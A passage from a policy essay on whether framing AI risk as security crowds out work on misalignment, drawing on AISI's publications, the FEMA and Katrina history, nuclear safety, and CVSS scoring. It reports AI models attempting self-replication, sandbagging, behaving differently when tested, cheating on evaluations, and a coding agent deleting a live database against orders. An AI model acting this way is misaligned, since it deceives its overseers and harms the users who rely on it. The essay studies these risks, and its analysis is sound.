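Most of the evidence on loss of control is about what models are able to do. On 11 tasks related to self-replication, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did well at getting money and computing power but badly at the later steps, such as keeping their access to the machines they had copied themselves onto. AISI thought they were unlikely to complete the whole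 sequence in the real world.

The report's other main topic is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Models could do this when researchers told them to. To check whether any did so unprompted, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. The monitor found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although a few models recognised that they were being tested and acted differently. The search does give some evidence about what models are disposed to do, but AISI acknowledged that it would have missed a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons.

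The institute's director presented the year's work mainly as security. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists ten achievements, with a heading for "critical vulnerabilities" but none for misalignment. Alignment appears within other items, as one of three sets of tests that the institute had deepened and as a subject of its new partnership with Google DeepMind. The headings give no sign that AISI had just raised millions of pounds for alignment research.

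Tests of disposition became more common from late 2025. That November, AISI published alignment evaluations of three of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 it described how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) called monitoring models "a priority research area" and concluded that it is getting harder.

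One of these findings came directly from security work. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. It had built those tests to measure how useful a model would be to a hacker, but they also produced evidence of models cheating without being asked. Funding for cyber testing can therefore produce some knowledge of misalignment, provided that someone checks the transcripts for it.

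There is much less evidence about the American institute. Shortly before the British renaming, the two countries' institutes ran joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the American institute became CAISI in June 2025, AISI's *Blog* has listed one joint evaluation with it, published in July 2026. It tested how good Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is at cyberattacks, and found that the model trails the leading closed American ones. The evaluation didn't measure dispositions, which is consistent with the tasks that Lutnick had set CAISI. But one joint test is little evidence about the work CAISI does alone, and it can't show that the American centre has dropped misalignment.

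### A count of AISI's posts

A count of publications gives a rough idea of where AISI's effort went. Its blog listed 97 posts between 5 February 2024 and 26 October 2026. They fall into three periods: the year or so before the renaming, the twelve months after it, and the eight months after that.

The sorting rule uses only each post's title and one-line summary. The misuse column covers misuse itself, attacks on AI systems, skills an attacker would want from a model (such as hacking), and defences against attackers. The misalignment column covers misalignment itself, skills a model would need to escape control, and ways of preventing, detecting or restraining misaligned behaviour. A post whose summary names both risks counts as both. Partnerships, software tools, measurement methods, studies of AI's effects on society and general news count as other.

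| Period | Misuse | Misalignment | Both | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to renaming | 3 (12%) | 1 (4%) | 0 | 21 (84%) | 25 |
| Year after renaming | 7 (21%) | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 18 (55%) | 33 |
| Mid-February to October 2026 | 13 (33%) | 13 (33%) | 0 | 13 (33%) | 39 |

Misalignment's share of posts rose from 4% to 21% and then to 33%. The exact numbers depend on debatable choices. In the last period, four of the posts under misalignment are borderline: one on flattery by chatbots, one on whether models admit to being AI, and two on what agents can find out or do inside a test environment. Two more were written only because AISI's own agents misbehaved during a test. Without these six, the share drops to 18% (7 of 39), still well above the share before the renaming.

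A narrower count, of posts reporting how models tend to behave when nobody has asked them to misbehave, bears more directly on the worry about dispositions. There were no such posts before the renaming and one in the following year, the November 2025 evaluation of the Claude models. There have been eight since then, including the two about AISI's own incident.

The Red Team changed most visibly. In the year after the renaming, one of the six posts under its name was about misalignment, and most of the others were about attacks and safeguards. Five of the six posts since then have been about misalignment. People who had practised breaking safeguards were now looking for bad behaviour in the models themselves, which gives some support to the idea that security skills help with both kinds of work.

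The blog count may understate theoretical work on alignment, because AISI does not blog about everything it publishes. Its list of research papers includes an entry from the Alignment team on 30 May 2026 that matches no blog post. A smaller sample, the ten papers AISI took to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in late 2025, shows a similar pattern to the blog. AISI's overview of those papers (AISI, 2025) put four under loss of control and two under safeguards against misuse. The four on loss of control dealt with models' abilities and inner workings, and none set out to measure how often a model misbehaves unprompted.

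The count of posts can't show that the renaming caused any of this. In its first year the institute mostly published news about itself, such as progress reports, agreements with other countries and calls for applications, and any young research body would have moved on to publishing results. Models also became much more capable over the same period. An agent that can't finish a simple task gives researchers little misbehaviour to study, so interest in misalignment would probably have grown under any name. The count also doesn't measure money or effort, since the announcement of £27 million in grants and a note about voting each count as one post.

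### Growth and share

Someone who thinks the security framing crowds out concern about misalignment could accept all these increases and still object that AISI has grown, so its work on misalignment could have grown too while making up a shrinking share of the total.

Misalignment's share of the blog's posts rose in both periods after the renaming, and was level with misuse's share in each. Both shares grew as the share of general news and methods posts, shown in the last column, shrank. If concern about attackers had been crowding out misalignment, misuse should have pulled ahead, particularly in 2026, when the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and its successors alarmed governments. It didn't, though 14 posts in one period and 26 in the next are too few to rule out a modest shift.

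The answer is stronger when applied to money. The one large sum that AISI has publicly tied to alignment was for a single round of grants, with no second round in 2026. The largest new sums came in a package that ministers justified by cyber and biological threats, and £100 million of that is for a biosecurity laboratory. Suppose that AISI spends a third of its planned £60 million a year, or £20 million, on misalignment (the fraction is invented, though it matches the recent share of posts). If the extra £120 million arrives over two years and all of it goes to cyber testing, the annual budget doubles and misalignment's share falls to a sixth. Misalignment work would still receive £20 million a year, so AISI could truthfully say that it had made no cuts.

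Even that might not be crowding out, because the government may have provided the extra £120 million only because it was worried about attacks. In 2025 it was planning to freeze AISI's budget.

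## How one risk has displaced another in other fields

No otherwise identical institute kept AISI's old name, so AISI's own record isn't enough to tell whether the security framing reduced concern about misalignment. Other fields offer better comparisons. Psychologists have studied whether the pandemic made people worry less about climate change, and US officials have investigated whether preparing for terrorism left the country less ready for hurricanes. The nuclear industry has had to guard the same reactors against both accidents and sabotage.

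### Why one risk might displace another

The simplest explanation is limited attention. A minister can read only so many briefings in a week, and if they are all about cyberattacks, a warning about misalignment may go unread even though nobody has decided it matters less. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in 1997 that people also have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about the environment falls when another worry rises. *Credible Threat* (2020), a study of how people see coronavirus and climate change, also calls this a "worry budget" and attributes it to limited mental capacity.

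When a budget is fixed, one risk can displace another even if people worry about both as much as before. If a department with £60 million spends £10 million more on defending against cyberattacks, its other programmes lose £10 million between them. They lose nothing if the extra £10 million is new money, but new money often comes with conditions, and people who depend on it will choose work that meets them.

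Security language can also change who deals with a problem and how. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It begins when someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the audience accepts this, the government can put the problem ahead of others and use measures people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy or emergency powers. For instance, it might respond to a disease outbreak with soldiers and curfews instead of leaving it to doctors and health budgets. The three generally thought it better to deal with problems through ordinary politics.

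The theory implies that a problem treated as a security threat gains priority but loses some of the people and remedies that could have helped with it. Renaming AISI was at most a mild case, since it involved no emergency powers. Still, the theory suggests that misalignment could lose out in two ways. Officials might not accept it as a security threat, in which case other risks would get priority over it. Or they might accept it and assign it to people who know how to restrict and monitor a model but not how to change its disposition.

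### Whether people have a finite pool of worry

Early research supported Weber's idea. After the 2008 recession, people became less concerned about climate change and expressed this by doubting that it was real or severe. The pandemic allowed a harder test. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 people in the UK in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown.

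Worry about climate change had hardly fallen. The researchers found no significant change on three of the four questions about its seriousness. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

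People went on worrying about climate change during the pandemic but talked about it much less. Evensen and colleagues also searched about 124 million tweets sent from the UK, and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

Wildfires in Australia and mass climate protests took place between the study's two surveys and may have offset a fall in worry. Other researchers have found that concern about climate change dropped during the pandemic or during armed conflicts, and the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025) calls the evidence mixed. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry since 2008. If familiarity protects a concern, misalignment is more likely to be displaced than climate change, because far fewer people had heard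 of it before AI risk was framed as a security problem.

### Whether one AI risk distracts from another

Critics have long complained that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

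Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms or, in the later experiments, how likely those harms were and how large their impact would be.

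The catastrophic headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how they affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
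| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, these numbers should be negative, and only one is. That drop, of 0.42 points, is not trivial. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will seem to succeed by luck. After they corrected for this, a drop of that size had a 5.1% probability of arising by chance, just above the usual 5% limit. The June experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every harm instead of one chosen at random, found no drop. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that any true fall in June was smaller than about 0.2 points. The only effect in the table that was clearly statistically significant after the correction was the 0.18-point increase in February.

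*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured how people felt after reading five headlines, which is very different from following the news for years. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas an official with a fixed budget can't give every risk more money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point, that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test the security framing. Researchers could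 adapt the design to do so by showing people headlines about AI-enabled cyberattacks and then asking how much they worry about models that act against their developers' wishes.

### Hurricanes and terrorism

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is an example of an institution, and not just public opinion, turning towards security. The government created FEMA in 1979 so that one agency would prepare for disasters, respond to them and reduce the damage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress made it part of the new Department of Homeland Security, effective in 2003.

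President Bush had wanted FEMA to run all preparation for terrorism as well. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House of Representatives committee's report on the response to Hurricane Katrina, explains that Congress instead gave much of that work to the Office for Domestic Preparedness. This office came from the Justice Department and had close ties to the police. Later in 2003, Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, decided to move most grants for states and cities there too. His aides argued that in an age of terrorism, preparedness needed a law enforcement component. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, objected that the move would separate the people who respond to disasters from those who prepare for them, but Ridge overruled him.

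The transfer included the only grants through which FEMA had helped states prepare for natural hazards. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006), the new office then wrote the yearly guidance for these grants without input from FEMA's experts on natural hazards. Securitization theory would predict this kind of change in personnel.

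Congress also tied most of the money to terrorism. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's spending auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that three programmes explicitly focused on terrorism received almost $2.4 billion that year, while programmes for hazards of all kinds received about $960 million. The two largest terrorism programmes had grown from about $130 million in 2001 to almost $2 billion. Funding for all hazards also grew, but more slowly, so the share for natural disasters fell.

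A smaller share may not matter if the money buys things that are useful in any disaster. Of the 36 capabilities the department wanted in police, fire and medical services, GAO found that 30, such as search and rescue, applied to both terrorism and natural disasters. However, the five capabilities for preventing an emergency all concerned terrorist attacks. Of the 39 local emergency departments that responded to a question about federal training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these covered all hazards.

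Under these rules, Terry Ebbert, New Orleans's director of homeland security, was refused permission to spend grant money on cheap aluminium boats that firefighters and police could use to rescue people trapped by floods. In Alabama, officials said the rules required almost all of their roughly 50 exercises a year to include a terrorist threat, though they thought natural disasters were much more likely. Suzanne Mencer, who had run the grants office, replied that some officials had read the rules too narrowly, and that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters as long as it would also be useful in a terrorist attack.

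In April 2005 Dave Liebersbach, president of the association of state emergency managers, warned Congress that FEMA would lose its ability to handle major hurricanes in about five years if it kept neglecting hazards other than terrorism. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast four months after his warning and killed more than 1,300 people.

### Whether the move caused the failure

The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that terrorism had "overshadowed" natural hazards in the department "both in perception and in application". The House committee wrote that FEMA's poor performance in a disaster of this size was "all but inevitable" because the agency had lost control over preparedness, experienced staff had left and its emergency response teams were in poor condition.

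The best evidence of decline concerns those teams. William Carwile, who led the federal response in Mississippi, testified that FEMA used to have a hand-picked team of about 125 people who trained together regularly. After 2002, the teams lost their funding. FEMA split them into smaller units, training stopped, and they lost their dedicated communications equipment. FEMA's senior disaster coordinators warned Brown about this in June 2004. Even so, Carwile claimed only that trained teams would have made "some difference".

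FEMA's lack of preparation for Hurricane Katrina was probably not all due to its move into the Department of Homeland Security. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that before 2001 FEMA had made almost no plans for catastrophic natural disasters, apart from hurricane evacuation studies. It began planning for a major hurricane in New Orleans that year and held a large planning exercise, Hurricane Pam, in 2004, after it had joined the new department. Staff said they lacked the money to finish the plans, but FEMA had been independent for more than twenty years before it started them. The Senate committee that investigated Katrina says on its *Hurricane Katrina* page that it wanted FEMA to be able to handle a catastrophe of that size "for the first time in its history", which implies that FEMA had lacked that ability even before the move.

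Officials also disagreed about whether FEMA had lost money. Brown said FEMA's basic operating budget had shrunk by 14.8% since 2003. The department's chief financial officer replied that most of the transfers either moved with work that other offices had taken over or drew on unspent funds, including $30.6 million left from the 2002 Winter Olympics. Some of the staff who left had reached retirement age. The storm was also enormous, and the House committee acknowledged that in some respects FEMA had responded on a larger scale than ever before.

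Not every investigator wanted FEMA to be independent again. The Senate committee proposed replacing it with a stronger body that would still be part of the Department of Homeland Security, according to Government Technology's *Hurricane Katrina Report and Recommendations Pass Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee*. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had argued that the department could reinforce FEMA with staff and equipment from its other agencies.

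So terrorism clearly displaced natural hazards in the grant rules, in exercises and in decisions about who should prepare the states. It is much less certain how many of the failures in New Orleans followed from this, since FEMA might also have failed there in 2000, before the shift. The priorities persisted even after Katrina discredited them. Chris Currie of the Government Accountability Office told Fortune (2020) that most preparedness grants since 2001 had gone to counter-terrorism. Fifteen years after Katrina, only one of FEMA's three main preparedness programmes would fund work unrelated to terrorism.

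### Accidents and sabotage at nuclear plants

The 2001 attacks also made governments more worried about terrorism at nuclear power plants. The plants already had detailed safety rules but comparatively little security guidance, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that issues standards for the industry, had to fit a growing security effort into an established safety regime.

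The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), written by a group of safety experts, begins with what safety and security have in common. Both exist to protect people and the environment from radiation, and the acceptable risk should be the same whether the cause is an accident or sabotage. Many precautions also serve both purposes. The concrete and steel around a reactor contain radioactive material after an accident and also block attackers. Backup equipment protects against a breakdown and forces a saboteur to destroy several targets instead of one.

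Other safety and security precautions conflict. A barrier that delays intruders can also delay firefighters or trap workers who need to escape. Heavy armour makes equipment harder to inspect and repair. Switching off an area's power for maintenance may disable its surveillance cameras. Safety staff share reports of faults widely so that other plants can avoid them, whereas security staff tell as few people as possible about a weakness, in case an attacker learns of it.

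The IAEA group wanted governments to make sure that security rules do not compromise safety, or the reverse. Many countries have a single regulator for both, and the group told countries with two to make them consult each other. Within a plant, one chain of management should be responsible for both safety and security. If specialists from the two fields can't resolve a conflict, the plant should choose whatever minimises the overall risk to the public. This rule prevents either side from winning just because its subject is more politically urgent.

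These are recommendations, and the IAEA group did not measure how well plants follow them. Thirteen years later, *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), by the IAEA's safety and security advisers, reported that the two fields had mostly worked independently. It still called for a shared culture and a common glossary, because people in the two fields used the same terms differently. The nuclear industry therefore shows that joint rules are possible, but gives less evidence about how well they work. It also shows that attention to safety can recover, though only after a disaster in this case, when the Fukushima accident in 2011 led operators around the world to re-examine their protection against earthquakes and floods.

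### When displacement happens, and how far AI fits

Public worry seems to be the weakest of the proposed causes of displacement. In the best studies, people who heard about a new threat kept worrying about the old one. FEMA's case suggests that displacement depends more on who controls the money and what they let others spend it on. State officials in Alabama still worried about storms, but they needed federal grants, and those grants had to be tied to terrorism.

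AISI has not been in that position so far. Its largest known grant fund was for alignment, and no published rule requires its researchers to present their work as protection against attackers. The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 could change this. If ministers limit the money to the threats they used to justify it, and exclude misalignment, AISI will resemble an American state in 2005, with a growing budget and less freedom over how to spend it. Lutnick's instruction that CAISI should study "demonstrable risks" is closer to the American grant rules, though it does not formally forbid other work.

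Changes in personnel have also been milder in Britain than at FEMA, where experts on natural hazards lost control of the grants to an office with a background in law enforcement. AISI gained a criminal misuse team and closer ties with the security agencies, but it kept its alignment researchers, and its Red Team shifted its work towards misalignment.

Work on misalignment is also easier to set aside than nuclear safety was, because nuclear safety had its own regulators, treaties and technical standards before terrorism became the main worry. In Britain, work on misalignment depends largely on what ministers and AISI's directors choose to support. They have supported it since 2025, but a later government could withdraw that support without repealing any law.

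Displacement does less damage when the same precautions work against both risks. A radio bought to respond to a terrorist attack also works in a hurricane, and a system that stops intruders from copying a company's files may also stop the company's own AI agent from copying them. But the boats Ebbert wanted were useful mainly in a flood, and he didn't get them. The equivalent in AI is research on why models acquire bad dispositions and how to train them differently. This research offers little protection against a human attacker, so it would probably be the first to lose funding if every project had to be justified as security work.

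## What happens when misalignment is reported as a vulnerability

After 2001, American states prepared mainly for the disasters that their grants would pay for. Computer security also favors certain problems, because companies fix the flaws that people report as vulnerabilities, and many use a severity score to decide which to fix first. People can report a misaligned model the same way, but the process suits some parts of the problem much better than others.

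### How companies handle software vulnerabilities

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially written request makes a web server reveal its administrator's password. The researcher tells only the company that makes the server, so that criminals don't learn of the flaw before a fix exists. The company confirms the flaw by sending the same request to its own copy of the server. The flaw then gets an identifier in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can tell which flaw is being discussed.

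Next, an analyst rates its severity from 0 to 10, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit organisation FIRST maintains. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* gives this flaw a score of 7.5 in a worked example. Finally, the company writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and publishes it with a description. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publish their findings after it passes, whether or not the patch is ready.

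Reporting a software vulnerability privately makes sense because an attacker could use the information. The vulnerability's identifier has to refer to a bounded component, such as versions 2.1 to 2.4 of a server. The company that receives the report can confirm only what it can reproduce, and it can close the case only if a patch removes the flaw without changing the rest of the program.

Some ordinary flaws are also hard to trigger reliably. A race condition, for example, depends on two operations happening in an unlucky order, so an attacker may have to try many times. But the faulty code is in a known place, and someone can rewrite it.

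### Filling in a report for a misaligned agent

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Suppose a tester checks another agent for the same behaviour by asking it to repair a failing program and leave the live database alone. The tester runs the task 100 times on copies, and in 30 of those trials the agent deletes the database and the program stops working. Nobody hid instructions in the agent's files or tampered with its training.

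The table compares the tester's report with one about the web server.

| Field | Web server | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Versions 2.1 to 2.4 | Model, instructions, tools and settings |
| Attacker | Anyone on the internet | Empty |
| Cause | A faulty piece of code | Unknown |
| Steps to reproduce | Send this request | Set this task; 30 failures in 100 trials |
| Impact | Attacker learns the password | Lost data, stopped program |
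| Workaround | Block such requests | Cut off access to live databases |
| Patch | Corrected code | Empty, or "retrain the model" |
| Check of the patch | Send the request again | Run many more trials |

The impact and workaround fields of a vulnerability report work well for misalignment. Losing a database is equally bad whatever caused it, and an operator who reads the report can cut off the agent's access to live data the same day.

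The product field needs more detail than usual because an agent's behaviour depends on more than the model. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, also lists the guardrails, the software that manages the agent's planning and memory, and the tools it can use. The forum notes that a different firm may control each layer. The tester therefore has to work out who should receive the report, and the company that receives it may be unable to retrain the model.

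Secrecy is also less useful when no attacker is involved. The agent will keep deleting databases whether or not anyone publishes the report, so each week of delay leaves customers exposed while withholding little that would help criminals.

Whether the developer can reproduce the behaviour depends on how often it occurs and how many times they repeat the task. If the agent fails 30% of the time, ten trials have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. But if it fails only 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that ten trials would produce none, and the developer might close the report as impossible to reproduce. At that rate, an agent that carried out 1,000 such tasks a week would still delete about ten databases.

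The patch is the hardest field of a vulnerability report to fill in for misalignment, because the developer can't point to a faulty line of code and retraining may change other behaviour as well. It is also hard to show that retraining has worked. A model that still fails 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. Even a long run of clean trials may be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested.

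A busy company could easily fill in the workaround field, leave the patch field empty and close the case. Its customers' databases would be safer, but the model would still tend to delete data wherever it had access.

### Working out a severity score

CVSS version 3.1 takes eight inputs. Four describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, records whether the attack reaches systems outside the flawed component's authority. The analyst rates each of the first seven with a word such as "low" or "high", which stands for a number. Scope has no number of its own, but it changes the formula and some of the numbers for the privileges an attacker needs.

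Take a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet (0.85), at will (0.77), without any existing privileges (0.85) and without help from a user (0.85). Using the formulas in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the analyst first calculates exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

If the attacker can read everything, change everything and shut the system down, each of the three kinds of damage counts as 0.56. With scope unchanged, the impact is:

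6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 5.87

The two parts add up to 9.76. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 9.8, which counts as "critical".

The calculation doesn't include how often a model misbehaves when nobody is attacking it. A model that does this kind of damage unprompted in 80% of trials and one that does it in 30% would both score 9.8 if the analyst chose the same words for each.

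Attack complexity is the input closest to frequency. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, says complexity is high if an attack needs several attempts. Applying this rule to both models would change the complexity value from 0.77 to 0.44 and give both a score of 8.1. Rating complexity low for the first model and high for the second would give them different scores, but a model that misbehaved in 3% of trials would then get the same 8.1 as the second model, which misbehaved in 30%.

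Leaving frequency out is reasonable because CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, and FIRST warns against using it alone to assess risk. Frequency also matters less when there is an attacker, who can try again if an attack fails. But no one chooses when a misaligned agent fails, so the failure rate largely determines the damage. Over 1,000 tasks, the first model would cause about 800 incidents and the second about 300.

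#### Scoring the agent that deletes databases

Another difficulty is that the score for the imaginary tester's agent depends on who counts as the attacker. Deleting the database destroys data and stops the program but reveals no secrets. The impact is therefore high for integrity and availability and none for confidentiality, which gives an impact score of 5.18.

If the analyst treats the agent as the attacker, the agent is already inside the system (0.55), has an ordinary user's privileges (0.62 with scope unchanged) and needs a person to set it a task (0.62). The score is then 6.6, or "medium". If setting the task doesn't count as taking part in the attack, the score rises to 7.1, or "high". If the analyst instead described the agent as a service that any stranger on the internet could trigger, the score would be 9.1, or "critical".

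The score could even be zero. FIRST tells analysts to count only the extra access, privileges or "other negative outcome" that an attacker gains by exploiting a flaw. An agent that already had permission to delete the database gained no extra access. The lost data should probably count as a negative outcome, but a strict analyst could argue that the agent only used permissions its owner had given it. None of these scores depends on how often the agent failed, which was in 30 of 100 trials.

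Some misaligned behaviour, such as an agent flattering its user into a bad decision, would get an overall CVSS score of zero on any reading, because it does none of the three kinds of damage that CVSS counts.

The formula is quite reliable for ordinary software flaws. FIRST's experts rated real vulnerabilities by hand, and mathematicians then fitted the formula to their ratings. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested it by asking 12 experts to compare 66 types of vulnerability, which covered 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US national database. The formula's scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most, from the closest set of scores that agreed with the experts' combined judgement. But the experts were comparing software flaws, so these results give no reason to trust the formula for a model's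 disposition.

#### Whether newer scoring systems solve the problem

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023 and replaced the scoring formula with a lookup table based on experts' rankings. The specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs from attack complexity. A new input, attack requirements, covers flaws that depend on particular conditions, including flaws that an attacker may have to try several times to exploit. It has only two values, "none" and "present".

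"None" applies when an attack works in "all or most instances", so an analyst might use it for the model that fails 80% of the time and "present" for the one that fails 30% of the time. This would stretch the definition, which is about the conditions in which software runs. It would also give failure rates of 30% and 3% the same value. Version 4.0 also has an input called "safety", but it concerns physical injury to people, as Wixey explains in *Prioritizing patching*, a guide for the security company Sophos.

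OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a scoring system for AI agents in March 2026. It starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for ten traits of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory. The analyst rates each trait 0, 0.5 or 1:

extra points = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier depends on whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, and is normally 0.97. Strong safeguards can then reduce the total by up to a third.

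OWASP argues that because agents behave unpredictably, analysts need to shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but its scoring formula hardly reflects this shift. The most relevant trait in the formula is "non-determinism", meaning how much an agent's actions vary when its input stays the same. An agent that deleted a database in every trial would show no variation, so it could get a lower rating than one that deleted it in half of them. The trait also has little effect on the total score. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, raising non-determinism from 0.5 to 1 adds about 0.24 points.

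Most of the extra points reflect what an agent can do. Taken literally, the formula would give a score of 9.7 to an agent that had all ten traits in full and a flaw with a CVSS score of zero, however well the agent behaved. The score doesn't measure misalignment, though it may be a useful warning about a badly protected agent.

OWASP does recognise that patching may be the wrong response, for example when an agent's traits raise a flaw's score from 2.1 to 7.1. In such cases, it recommends giving the agent less autonomy, fewer tools and a shorter memory, with more human oversight. These measures could have saved the database, but they all restrict the agent, and OWASP does not list retraining the model.

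### How existing schemes treat harm without an attacker

NIST also publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, so it has no category for a disposition that a model picked up in ordinary training. That is reasonable for a list of attacks, and would become a problem only if a company treated it as a complete list of what can go wrong. NIST's January 2026 request for advice was broader and also covered misaligned models that nobody had compromised.

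OWASP's best-known list for agents includes misalignment. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced ten risks that hundreds of contributors helped define. Most involve an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in a document or steals an agent's credentials. The tenth, "rogue agents", covers "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and the example they give is Replit's deleted database.

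The OWASP entry on rogue agents is evidence against the claim that security people define AI risk to exclude misalignment, but it also combines different causes. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that an attack may start the problem, but an agent is rogue because of how it behaves afterwards. On this reading, the entry covers both an agent that hides its own aims and one that an outsider has hijacked.

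Someone has to disconnect the agent whether it was hijacked or is misaligned, but afterwards a hijacked agent needs better protection against outsiders, while a misaligned one needs different training. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This was a sensible change to the agent's environment, and it would have worked equally well if an attacker had caused the deletion.

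The scoring system that OWASP published three months later uses a different list of ten risks that omits rogue agents. The closest entry covers an agent that pursues the wrong goals because an attacker has manipulated it. An analyst scoring behaviour like that seen at Replit therefore has no worked example to follow.

In guidance from 2024, Microsoft makes a sharper distinction, rating AI vulnerabilities by their effect on security and assessing problems with a model's content separately, under its principles for responsible AI. Hidden instructions that let an attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything count as critical. A complaint that a model gave harmful advice without being attacked would presumably go through the responsible AI process. That could be the better place for it, as long as the team there has enough staff and authority to get the model changed.

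The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to treating misalignment as a central security concern. In June 2026 it named misaligned actions and access to private data as the main new challenges that agents pose. But it counts any action outside an agent's intended scope as misaligned, including one caused by an attacker. It focuses on attacks and adds that the same precautions may also help when an agent misunderstands a harmless request. Its precautions for the model itself are training it to prioritize security and to follow trusted instructions over untrusted ones. Neither is aimed at an agent that ignores its own user's instructions.

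#### Bounties and incident databases

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, have also favoured problems with a clear fix. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with what its models said because, it said, these were not separate bugs it could fix directly. Anthropic began offering bounties in 2024 for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many topics at once. A jailbreak needs a person who wants the model to misbehave, so these bounties mostly help prevent misuse. Neither scheme, as first designed, would have paid the tester who found the agent deleting databases.

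Incident databases have fewer requirements for reports than vulnerability programs do. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, accepts reports of harm or near harm involving an AI system, even if there is no attacker or patch. It includes the Replit database deletion. But its editors rely largely on press coverage, so they miss failures that companies don't disclose. They also don't know how many times an agent did the same task safely, so they can't calculate a failure rate.

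### What misalignment would gain and lose

Vulnerability reporting would still make work on misalignment more disciplined. Much of the evidence about models' dispositions comes from the developers and a few specialist bodies such as AISI. A public reporting channel would give customers and independent researchers somewhere to send what they find. A deadline would press the developer to respond, and a shared identifier would help two companies find out that the same model had damaged both their systems.

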